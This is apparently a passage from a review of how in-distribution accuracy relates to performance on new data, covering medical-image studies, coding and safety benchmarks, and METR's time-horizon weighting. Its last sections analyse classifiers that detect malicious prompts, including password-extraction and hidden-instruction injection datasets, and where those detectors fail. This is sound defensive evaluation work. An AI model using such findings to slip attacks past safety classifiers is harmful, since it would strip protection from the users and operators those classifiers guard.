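The tumour images were the clearest exception that Miller and colleagues found. Models with 95 per cent accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, the same as guessing, to 95 per cent at a new hospital. The trend was also weak when they added ordinary random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs ($R^2 = 0.44$), but much stronger when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs ($R^2 = 0.93$).

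### Can a better model be worse on new data?

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) argues that higher in-distribution accuracy can even go with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. If a feature points to the right answer in the training data but the wrong one elsewhere, a model that relies on it more will be more accurate on the training data and less accurate elsewhere.

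They tested this on the tumour images. They took ten copies of one network, each pretrained from a different random start, and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new random starts and one to ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers. They also used a method that trains 24 classifiers together and penalises them for depending on the same features. Within most of the ten pretrained copies, classifiers that were more accurate at the training hospitals were less accurate at the new hospital. The pattern was faint among the ordinary classifiers, whose accuracies at the training hospitals hardly differed, and obvious among the deliberately varied ones.

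When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers with ten passes and plotted all ten copies together, the falling trends disappeared. The models formed a vertical band, with similar in-distribution accuracy but widely different accuracy at the new hospital. They argue that earlier studies missed inverse trends by sampling too narrow a range of models.

The two groups agree that the tumour images have no rising line, but they disagree about how far the line can guide developers. Miller and colleagues wrote that, on the shifts where they found a line, raising in-distribution performance reliably raises out-of-distribution performance, though they left open whether this is the best way to raise it. Teney and colleagues advise against choosing models by in-distribution accuracy alone, because this can discard the models that do best on new data. Using standard training methods, they found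 inverse trends to varying degrees on four of five further datasets. On a set of bird photographs and a set of research papers from different years, the training checkpoint with the highest in-distribution accuracy was often a poor choice for the new data. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how common such cases are.

A worst-group score doesn't necessarily make robustness easier to predict. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies *provenance shift*, in which the relationship between an example's source and its label changes after training. Across five training runs, in-distribution worst-group accuracy did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy after the shift. The size of the shift was a much better predictor. Five runs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but a team should not treat a good score on the worst hospital in its own test set as a forecast of accuracy at a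 new hospital.

Good results on one out-of-domain test set may not carry over to another. Robustness results on two test sets can appear to agree just because better models do well on both. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore removes the effect of in-domain performance before correlating language models' results on different out-of-domain test sets.

### Opposite trends within one test set

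Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that a rising line can result from averaging. Suppose three models have in-distribution accuracies of 80, 85 and 90 per cent, and accuracies of 60, 65 and 70 per cent on 1,000 images from a new hospital. The best model overall could still be the worst on 300 of those images, if the three models scored 60, 50 and 40 per cent on them and 60, 71 and 83 per cent on the other 700.

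To look for such images, Salaudeen and colleagues developed a search method called OODSelect. They train many models on the same domains and record a table $Z$, in which $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ classifies new example $j$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A selection $s$ assigns each example a 1 or a 0, for in or out. Model $i$'s accuracy on the selected examples is

$$A_i(s) = \frac{\sum_j s_j Z_{ij}}{\sum_j s_j}$$

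OODSelect looks for the selection of a fixed size $S$ that makes the correlation with in-distribution accuracy as low as possible:

$$\min_s\ \operatorname{corr}\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(A^{\text{ID}}),\ \Phi^{-1}(A(s))\right) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j s_j = S$$

The correlation is calculated across models, and $A^{\text{ID}}$ contains their in-distribution accuracies. There are too many possible selections to check each one, so the program lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1 and adds a penalty, $\lambda(S - \sum_j s_j)^2$, when the total differs from the intended size $S$. It can then improve the selection gradually, the way a neural network is trained.

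The team trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, ranging from older to recent image networks and, for text, from BERT to GPT-2. For chest X-rays, they report a correlation of 0.86 over all 71,433 images from the new hospital system and −0.60 on a selection of 55,000. For wildlife photographs from a new camera, the correlation was 0.89 over all 6,122 images and −0.77 on a selection of 1,000.

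For each dataset, the next table gives the largest selection with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less. The figures come from the full results, where the correlation for the 55,000 X-rays is −0.46 instead of −0.60.

| New data | All examples | Largest inverse selection | Share | Correlation, all | Correlation, selection | Rank correlation, selection |
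|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | **77%** | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 0.98 | **−0.96** | **−0.73** |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
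| Wildlife, camera L46 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The evidence is strongest for X-rays and toxic comments, where both correlations are negative and the selections are large. For PACS, only a small selection has a negative correlation, and the rank correlation is positive. The two measures also disagree for hospital 5, so a minority of models with extreme accuracies may explain the negative correlation there. Salaudeen and colleagues write that rank correlations lead to the same conclusions, which is true for the X-rays but not for PACS or hospital 5.

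You can't tell from the size of a selection how many of its examples cause the reversal. In the three-model example, each better model gets 30 fewer of the 300 difficult images right. Suppose each better model also gets 20 more right on 400 of the remaining 700 images. If we combine these 400 with the difficult 300, each better model still gets 10 fewer right overall, even though most of the selected images come from the group where better models do better. The same may be true of the X-rays. The correlation is −0.99 for a selection of 10,000 and about zero for 60,000, so the larger selections could contain a core of images with a strong inverse trend and many others with a weak trend in the opposite direction.

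In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes the co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best average model could be "the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The two percentages correspond to the selections for PACS and the X-rays. But a correlation of −0.46 means only that models with better in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse on the selection, and in-distribution accuracy explains about a fifth of the variation in accuracy there. The best model need not have come last or been wrong about most of those patients. The correlation also doesn't show how many points of accuracy the better models lost.

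### Did the search create the effect?

A search through thousands of examples for a negative correlation can find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues used separate models for the search and the test. They selected examples using 60 per cent of the models, chose the search settings with another 20 per cent and calculated the reported correlations on the last 20 per cent. A negative correlation that arose only by chance in the first group would not persist in the last.

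The models in the three groups were still similar, since a ResNet-50 could be in one group and a ResNet-152 in another. The researchers repeated the experiment with entirely different families of models for the search and the final test. The negative correlations became weaker, but the conclusions stayed the same.

They also compared OODSelect with two simpler selections. Random selections of 1,000 or more X-rays had correlations between 0.66 and 0.86, so taking a subset doesn't reverse the trend by itself. To check whether OODSelect had only found difficult cases, they also selected the examples that the most models got wrong. The correlation on these was usually near zero and rose as the selection grew. This comparison is uninformative at the smallest sizes, because almost every model probably gets every example wrong, leaving almost no variation in accuracy to correlate.

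The difficult examples don't always give the expected result. At hospital 5, the 2,500 most misclassified images had a correlation of −0.48 and a rank correlation of −0.74, compared with −0.61 and +0.26 for OODSelect's 2,500 images. For that hospital, the comparison doesn't separate misleading features from difficulty.

Wrong labels could also produce an inverse trend, because a more accurate model disagrees with them more often. But Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models that combine images and text and had no specific training on the tasks, and these showed positive correlations on the OODSelect examples, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. If wrong labels were the main cause, the better image-and-text models should have done worse too. This makes wrong labels less likely as a general explanation, and the inverse trend seems to depend on what the other models learned from the training domains.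 However, the paper notes that the image-and-text models may have seen these public datasets before.

The tests used new models but the same images, so they show that the trend is real for those images, but not that anyone could recognise similar patients in advance. The selected X-rays differ only modestly from the full set in their recorded conditions. For example, a category of pleural abnormality, affecting the lining of the lungs, appears in 68 per cent of the selected X-rays and 61 per cent of the full set. Attempts to use language models to describe the selected everyday photographs gave inconsistent results. A stronger test would find a selection rule using half of the images and check whether it picks out an inverse group in the other half.

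On this evidence, averaging can hide large groups of examples on which better models do worse, but how much it contributes to positive correlations in general is uncertain. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the conference abstract that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of combining different examples, and more strongly in the preprint that it "is often an artifact".

### Why equal domain weights would miss these failures

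Most of these selections lie within a single domain. The new X-rays all come from one institution, the wildlife photographs from one camera, and the PACS images from one style of drawing. The researchers searched each tumour hospital separately. A test set with only one domain, as in the GWFSS competition, has no domain weights to change, so reweighting can't reveal a failure that affects only some of a hospital's patients.

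A finer breakdown could reveal the problem if the records contain the right information. Among the wildlife photographs, the images OODSelect picks more often show partly hidden animals or were taken in infrared, so separate scores for day and night might expose some of the problem. The records for the tumour images include little beyond the hospital. OODSelect doesn't need such records, but it needs labels for the new examples and hundreds or thousands of trained models.

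Salaudeen and colleagues recommend using their published selections as additional tests. These would be useful, but the weaknesses of the models used to build them can strongly affect the results. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ordinary accuracy than that network scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while scores rose steeply among more accurate models. The rise began at the accuracy of the network used to select the photographs, so its starting point reflects how the test was made more than robustness.

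### Facial movements in five datasets

The choice between F1 and AUC can also change how large a drop appears. In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of facial action units, which are coded muscle movements such as raising the cheeks. They used leave-one-dataset-out evaluation on five datasets of faces. They counted a movement as detected whenever the detector's score exceeded 0.5, and did not adjust this threshold for the held-out dataset.

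Averaged over the 12 movements, F1 was 0.19 lower on unseen datasets than on the training datasets, while AUC was only 0.03 lower. F1 changed more than AUC for 11 of the 12 movements. Four movements had a statistically significant change in F1 on every unseen dataset that had labels for them, but no movement had a significant change in AUC on every such dataset.

Much of the difference comes from how often people make each movement. Raised cheeks appear in about half of the frames in the BP4D+ dataset and in 11.5 per cent of those in UNBC, which records people in pain. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical detector that always finds 80 per cent of the raised cheeks and gives a false alarm on 20 per cent of the other frames.

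| Unseen dataset | Frames with raised cheeks | AUC | F1 | F1 of the invented detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP4D+ | 49.8% | 0.931 | 0.848 | 0.80 |
| UNBC | 11.5% | 0.837 | 0.419 | 0.48 |

The invented detector recognises raised cheeks equally well in both datasets, but its F1 falls by 0.32 because false alarms make up more of its detections when raised cheeks are rare. The real detector's F1 fell by 0.43, so the difference in how often raised cheeks occur could account for most of that drop. Its AUC also fell, which the difference in frequency alone would not cause.

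A small drop in AUC therefore means that a detector still ranks frames fairly well, but not that it is ready for a new dataset. Making yes-or-no decisions also requires a suitable threshold, and Hinduja and colleagues conclude that the best threshold probably varies between datasets. Reporting both scores helps distinguish a poor ranking from a poor threshold. The in-distribution AUC also needs careful interpretation because it pools datasets with different frequencies, so it can rise or fall for the same reason as in the pneumonia study.

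Hinduja and colleagues also question how methods are ranked within BP4D+. When they changed which people were in the training and test sets, F1 for a single movement varied by an average of ±0.065. The 17 published methods they list differ by only 0.041 in mean F1, so they consider much of the ranking unreliable. This comparison is somewhat too strict, because an average over 12 movements varies less than the score for one. If the movements varied independently, the margin for the average would be about ±0.02, and the best and worst methods would probably differ by more than chance. Many of the smaller gaps could still be due to chance. The tests on unseen datasets covered only one detector, so it remains unknown whether the leading methods on BP4D+ would also lead on new data.

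## Do benchmarks for language models and safety classifiers have dominant domains?

Some benchmarks have a dominant domain. One software project supplies 46 per cent of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and another project supplies 54 per cent of the tasks in a newer benchmark. Other benchmarks limit their largest domains with caps, quotas or weights. It's harder to tell whether a different average would change the rankings, because many benchmarks publish only one score per model. A study of malicious-prompt classifiers gives results for every dataset, and the ranking of those classifiers does change with a different average.

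### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a language model can fix real software problems. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and has to change the code. A task counts as solved if the new code passes the tests that used to fail because of the problem and a selection of tests that already passed. The score is the percentage of tasks solved, so it is pooled accuracy with each task counted as one example.

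Nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, a framework for building websites, as Brand and Denain point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), a report for the research group Epoch AI. *SWE-ABS* (2026) gives the number of tasks from each project.

| Project | Tasks | Weight in the pooled score | Weight with equal projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | **46.2%** | 8.3% |
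| SymPy | 75 | 15.0% | 8.3% |
| Sphinx | 44 | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| Matplotlib | 34 | 6.8% | 8.3% |
| scikit-learn | 32 | 6.4% | 8.3% |
| Astropy | 22 | 4.4% | 8.3% |
| xarray | 22 | 4.4% | 8.3% |
| pytest | 19 | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| Pylint | 10 | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Requests | 8 | 1.6% | 8.3% |
| seaborn | 2 | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| Flask | 1 | 0.2% | **8.3%** |

The effective number of projects is 3.9. Django is less dominant than the Tsukuba wheat images were, but for each point a model gains on Django, it can still lose an average of up to 0.86 points on the other projects and raise its overall score.

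Weighting every project equally would be a poor remedy, because the single Flask task would then be worth 8.3 points. For a model that solves 80 per cent of the tasks in every project, the standard error would rise from 1.8 points to 4.7, and three quarters of the variance would come from three tasks, the one from Flask and the two from seaborn. Averaging over only the eight projects with at least 19 tasks would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points.

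Brand and Denain don't give success rates by project, so we can't tell from their report whether such an average would reorder the models. *SWE-ABS* adds stricter tests, meant to reject wrong fixes that the original tests accept, and produced them for 251 of the 500 tasks. The proportion was about 80 per cent for Astropy and Sphinx, 44 per cent for Django and 28 per cent for scikit-learn, so published scores may be inflated by different amounts in different projects. Averaging over projects instead of tasks raises the overall proportion from 50 to 62 per cent, or to 54 per cent if Flask and seaborn are excluded.

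By 2026 the benchmark had a more serious problem than its weights, because leading models had evidently seen material from some of its tasks during training. OpenAI stopped using it that February, after finding that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI still runs 484 of the 500 tasks, and Django must supply between 44 and 48 per cent of those 484.

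If one model has memorised more Django fixes than other models have, Django's large share of the benchmark magnifies that model's advantage. But no choice of weights would solve memorisation, since all 12 projects are public and popular.

### Newer coding benchmarks

Newer coding benchmarks vary widely in how concentrated they are. The counts below come from *SWE-EVO* (2025) and *MemTrace* (2026). Where a paper doesn't give the count for every project, the table shows the limits that the known counts imply.

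| Benchmark | Tasks | Projects | Largest project's share | Effective number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | 46% | 3.9 |
| *SWE-EVO* | 48 | 7 | **54%** | at most 3.0 |
| SWE-Milestone | 98 | 7 | 23% | 6.4 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 91 | at most 20% | at least 20 |

In SWE-EVO, 26 of the 48 tasks come from dvc, a tool for managing data. The paper treats this as a caveat and attributes it to strict requirements for including projects and versions. It argues that the score doesn't favour any one project, because success rates are low in all of them. However, its rates for each project are averages over 11 models, so they can show that dvc is about as hard as the other projects, but not whether the models rank differently on dvc.

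DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 projects, so no project can dominate it. The tasks are less evenly spread across programming languages. TypeScript, Python and Go have 34 or 35 tasks each, while JavaScript and Rust have five each. A team that works in Rust would learn little from the overall score about how well a model handles Rust.

A benchmark can also become more balanced as a side effect of other choices. *RealSWE* (2026) starts from 1,229 tasks, including all 500 from SWE-bench Verified, and keeps the 381 whose descriptions contain certain kinds of information. Django makes up 22.5 per cent of the rejected tasks, so only about 40 of its 231 tasks remain. No project supplies more than 12.3 per cent of the selected tasks, so the effective number of projects is at least 8. The paper checks this concentration, along with task difficulty and fix size.

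### How METR limits large families of tasks

Tasks of one length can dominate a benchmark too. Brand and Denain cite estimates that about 91 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and that only three tasks would take more than four hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, avoids this problem by making task length part of its measure. It reports a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model is predicted to complete 50 per cent of the time.

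METR still has to decide how much each task should count, because many of its tasks are variations on a theme. METR (2026) described the rule in March, when it had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. Suppose a task takes a person time $t$. The probability that a model completes it is taken to be

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the results by maximising

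$$\sum_t \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_t}}\Big(S_t\log p_t + (1-S_t)\log(1-p_t)\Big)$$

Here $S_t$ is the model's success rate on the task and $n_t$ is the number of tasks in the same family. A family of $n$ tasks has a total weight of $n/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}$, so the weighting follows the power-law rule from the section on training, with $\alpha = 0.5$. A family of 20 tasks counts about 4.5 times as much as a family of one. It has about 4 per cent of the total weight, compared with 9 per cent if all tasks counted equally and just over 1 per cent if all families did.

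Dropping this weighting changes the time horizons by less than 10 per cent. Two models could therefore swap places only if their horizons were within about 22 per cent of each other. The effect looked somewhat larger in an earlier comparison, in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A simpler method without the weighting usually gave results within 25 per cent of the original, and METR thought the weighting explained most of the difference. But the simpler method also used only overall success rates, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the weighting.

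In a fitted curve, a domain's share of the tasks is a poor guide to its influence, and a few individual tasks can matter more than the weighting rule. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, about 15 per cent of the total, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributed almost all of the drop to losing the five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Those five are 2 per cent of the tasks, but they had a large effect because few tasks were hard enough to show where the strongest model began to fail.

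METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. It estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping task families, then tasks within families, then attempts at each task. The resulting intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. METR also leaves out one family at a time to check how well different curves predict results on unfamiliar tasks.

These figures all apply to the tasks METR used in early 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

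### Subjects, task types and unsafe requests

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is much less concentrated than SWE-bench Verified. It has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. The largest subject, professional law, has 1,534 questions, or 10.9 per cent, while ten subjects have 100 each. The effective number of subjects is about 30.

Some published MMLU scores are averages over questions, and others are averages over subjects. A model that leads another by ten points in law and ties everywhere else is 1.1 points ahead by question but only 0.2 points ahead by subject. The choice of average can therefore reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores, and scores averaged in different ways shouldn't be compared.

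MMTEB tests *text embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text and let a search engine find similar texts. Its main multilingual version has about 130 tasks of nine types, and about a third are classification tasks. The leaderboard shows a mean over tasks, which gives classification about a third of the weight, and a mean over task types, which gives it a ninth.

The leaderboard orders models by a third score, the *Borda count*. A model gets one point for each model it beats on each task, and its Borda count is the total across all tasks. This produces the same order as average rank, apart from the handling of ties. It prevents a task with unusually large score differences from dominating, but every task still has equal weight, so classification keeps about a third of the total weight. As with average rank, adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of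 two strong ones.

SORRY-Bench, which tests whether language models refuse unsafe requests, deals with imbalance when choosing examples. It found that earlier test sets covered some topics much more than others. Requests about fraud, for example, were more than three times as common as requests about self-harm. To avoid this, SORRY-Bench uses ten basic requests for each of 44 categories, so every category has 2.3 per cent of the weight, whether the average is over requests or over categories.

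Balancing the categories makes each category's refusal rate less precise, because one answer changes it by ten points. Equal numbers also don't reflect how often people make each kind of request or how much harm a wrong answer could do. Researchers would need to score the same models on a balanced and an unbalanced set, using the same judging rules, to find out whether the balancing changed any conclusions about which models are safer.

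### Malicious prompts: balanced data, uneven results

*When Benchmarks Lie*, the study of malicious-prompt classifiers mentioned earlier, shows that much can go wrong even when no dataset dominates. Its author, Max Fomin, combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47 per cent of them malicious. Most datasets were capped at 10,000 prompts. With two similar datasets merged, the largest of the 17 has 14 per cent of the prompts, and the effective number of datasets is 10.7.

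The caps made a large difference. The Mosscap dataset, which contains attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, originally had about 224,000 prompts. If its cap had been removed and the others kept, it would have supplied 70 per cent of the collection.

The main classifier is a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, applied to the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin first tested it by *cross-validation*, which splits the pooled prompts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Fomin repeated the comparison between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out evaluation with three other language models, and the AUC was lower under leave-one-dataset-out evaluation every time.

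| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | **0.920** |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | **0.829** |

The four have almost the same accuracy in cross-validation, but their accuracy on left-out datasets differs by up to nine points. The true gaps between cross-validation accuracy and left-out accuracy could be slightly larger than those in the table, because Fomin chose the layer for some models based on accuracy on the left-out datasets.

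For the main classifier, the size-weighted accuracy on left-out datasets is 81.8 per cent and the domain-averaged accuracy is 80.6 per cent. Fomin takes this small difference as confirmation that large datasets don't dominate the results. But accuracy on individual datasets ranges from 99.6 per cent on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, to 42.8 per cent on HarmBench. HarmBench contains only malicious prompts, so the classifier missed more than half of them.

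HarmBench's 400 prompts have 0.4 per cent of the weight in the size-weighted average and 5.9 per cent in the domain average, which weights all domains equally. Detecting all of them would raise the size-weighted average by 0.2 points and the domain average by 3.4. But someone who sees only the domain average of 80.6 per cent still can't tell that the classifier fails on HarmBench.

The average drop in accuracy also depends on how the datasets are weighted. Six datasets have official test sets, which Fomin did not cap, and Mosscap supplies 57 per cent of those examples. Accuracy on the six falls by 1.2 to 25.4 points when the classifier has not trained on the dataset. The average fall is 14 points if the datasets count equally and 20 points if they are weighted by test set size. These averages are approximate because the accuracies with and without that training come from different samples.

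### Why rebalancing didn't help

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. A classifier can label prompts from these datasets correctly just by recognising the dataset, much as the pneumonia classifier could use the hospital to predict the diagnosis. The datasets are easy to recognise: another classifier, trained on the same activations to name the dataset a prompt came from, was right 89 per cent of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mixture of malicious and harmless prompts.

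Fomin tried seven standard fixes, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B. The table gives the change in overall performance on left-out datasets.

| Fix | Change, points |
|---|---|
| Train on features that hide which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | **−1.75** |
| Give each dataset equal weight in training | −1.0 |
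| Weight each example by one over the square root of its dataset's size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Remove 22 features whose usefulness depends on particular datasets | **+0.7** |

The third fix is the equal sampling described earlier, and the fourth is METR's rule applied to training. Both made the classifier slightly worse. This isn't surprising, since the training data had no dominant dataset, and reweighting its datasets doesn't add examples of unfamiliar attacks.

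The second fix, which removed the directions that identify the dataset, lowered overall performance by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions instead lowered it by only 0.02 points, so the directions removed by the fix must also help to identify attacks. The fix raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34 on another, which the overall figure doesn't show.

Balancing the datasets, which is easy and takes few resources, was not enough in these experiments. Fomin notes that other settings might work better, particularly for the first fix, whose results varied between training runs, so the experiments don't rule out these methods.

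Some of the errors come from the decision threshold. In the main results, a prompt counts as malicious if its score exceeds 0.5, but the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the mixed datasets. Nobody would know the best threshold for a new source of prompts in advance.

### Which classifier comes first?

The study also compares the main classifier with two alternatives. One uses *sparse features*, which rewrite the activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number stands for a recognisable concept. The other replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. The three classifiers rank in the same order on the size-weighted and domain-averaged scores, but not on other scores. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published accuracies for each dataset.

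| | Raw activations | Sparse features | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-weighted accuracy | **81.8** | 74.5 | 80.1 |
| Domain-averaged accuracy | **80.6** | 76.4 | 79.7 |
| Worst-dataset accuracy | 42.8 | 26.1 | **44.8** |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 2.24 | 2.12 | **1.65** |

Raw activations lead sparse features by 7.3 points when datasets are weighted by size, but by only 4.2 when each dataset has equal weight. Most of the 7.3 points comes from BIPIA, the biggest dataset, which contains malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails and tables. Raw activations lead there by 37 points, which adds 5.3 points to the size-weighted lead. Sparse features are more accurate on nine of the 17 datasets. On Gemma-3-27B they are also ahead overall, by 76.2 per cent to 68.3, so the advantage of raw activations may be specific to Llama.

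The neural network beats the main classifier on 11 datasets, loses on four and ties on two. Its average is lower mainly because it scores 26 points worse on one dataset of malicious emails. If Mosscap had kept all 224,000 prompts instead of being capped, and the accuracies had stayed the same, the neural network would have led on size-weighted accuracy by 83.0 per cent to 80.2.

Which of two classifier settings scores higher can depend on the average used. The classifier can read the activations at the end of the user's message or just before the model's reply begins. At Llama's final layer, reading at the end of the message gives a higher size-weighted accuracy (81.8 against 78.9) but a slightly lower domain average (80.6 against 80.9). Reading just before the reply instead raises accuracy on HarmBench from 43 to 65 per cent and lowers it on the malicious emails from 71 to 29. The email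 dataset is 25 times as large, so it affects the size-weighted score far more. The 0.3-point difference in the domain average is too small to justify a choice by itself, and a team would do better to look at the two datasets and decide which kind of attack it needs to stop.

### Are the left-out datasets really new?

Leaving out one dataset is a weak test if a similar one remains in the training data. HarmBench and AdvBench both contain direct requests for harmful material. When Fomin left out both at once, accuracy on the pair fell from 71.1 to 44.6 per cent. For the other attack categories tested this way, leaving out the whole category instead of one dataset lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

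The harmless datasets also overlap. Fomin found that 10.5 per cent of prompts, all of them harmless, were exact copies shared between datasets. When one dataset is left out of training, copies of its prompts remain in the others, so the accuracies on harmless prompts may be a little too high.

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation also requires training a new classifier for each dataset. That takes minutes for a logistic regression but could require too much compute to be practical for a large model. The evaluation doesn't test a classifier against attackers who study it and change their prompts to evade it.
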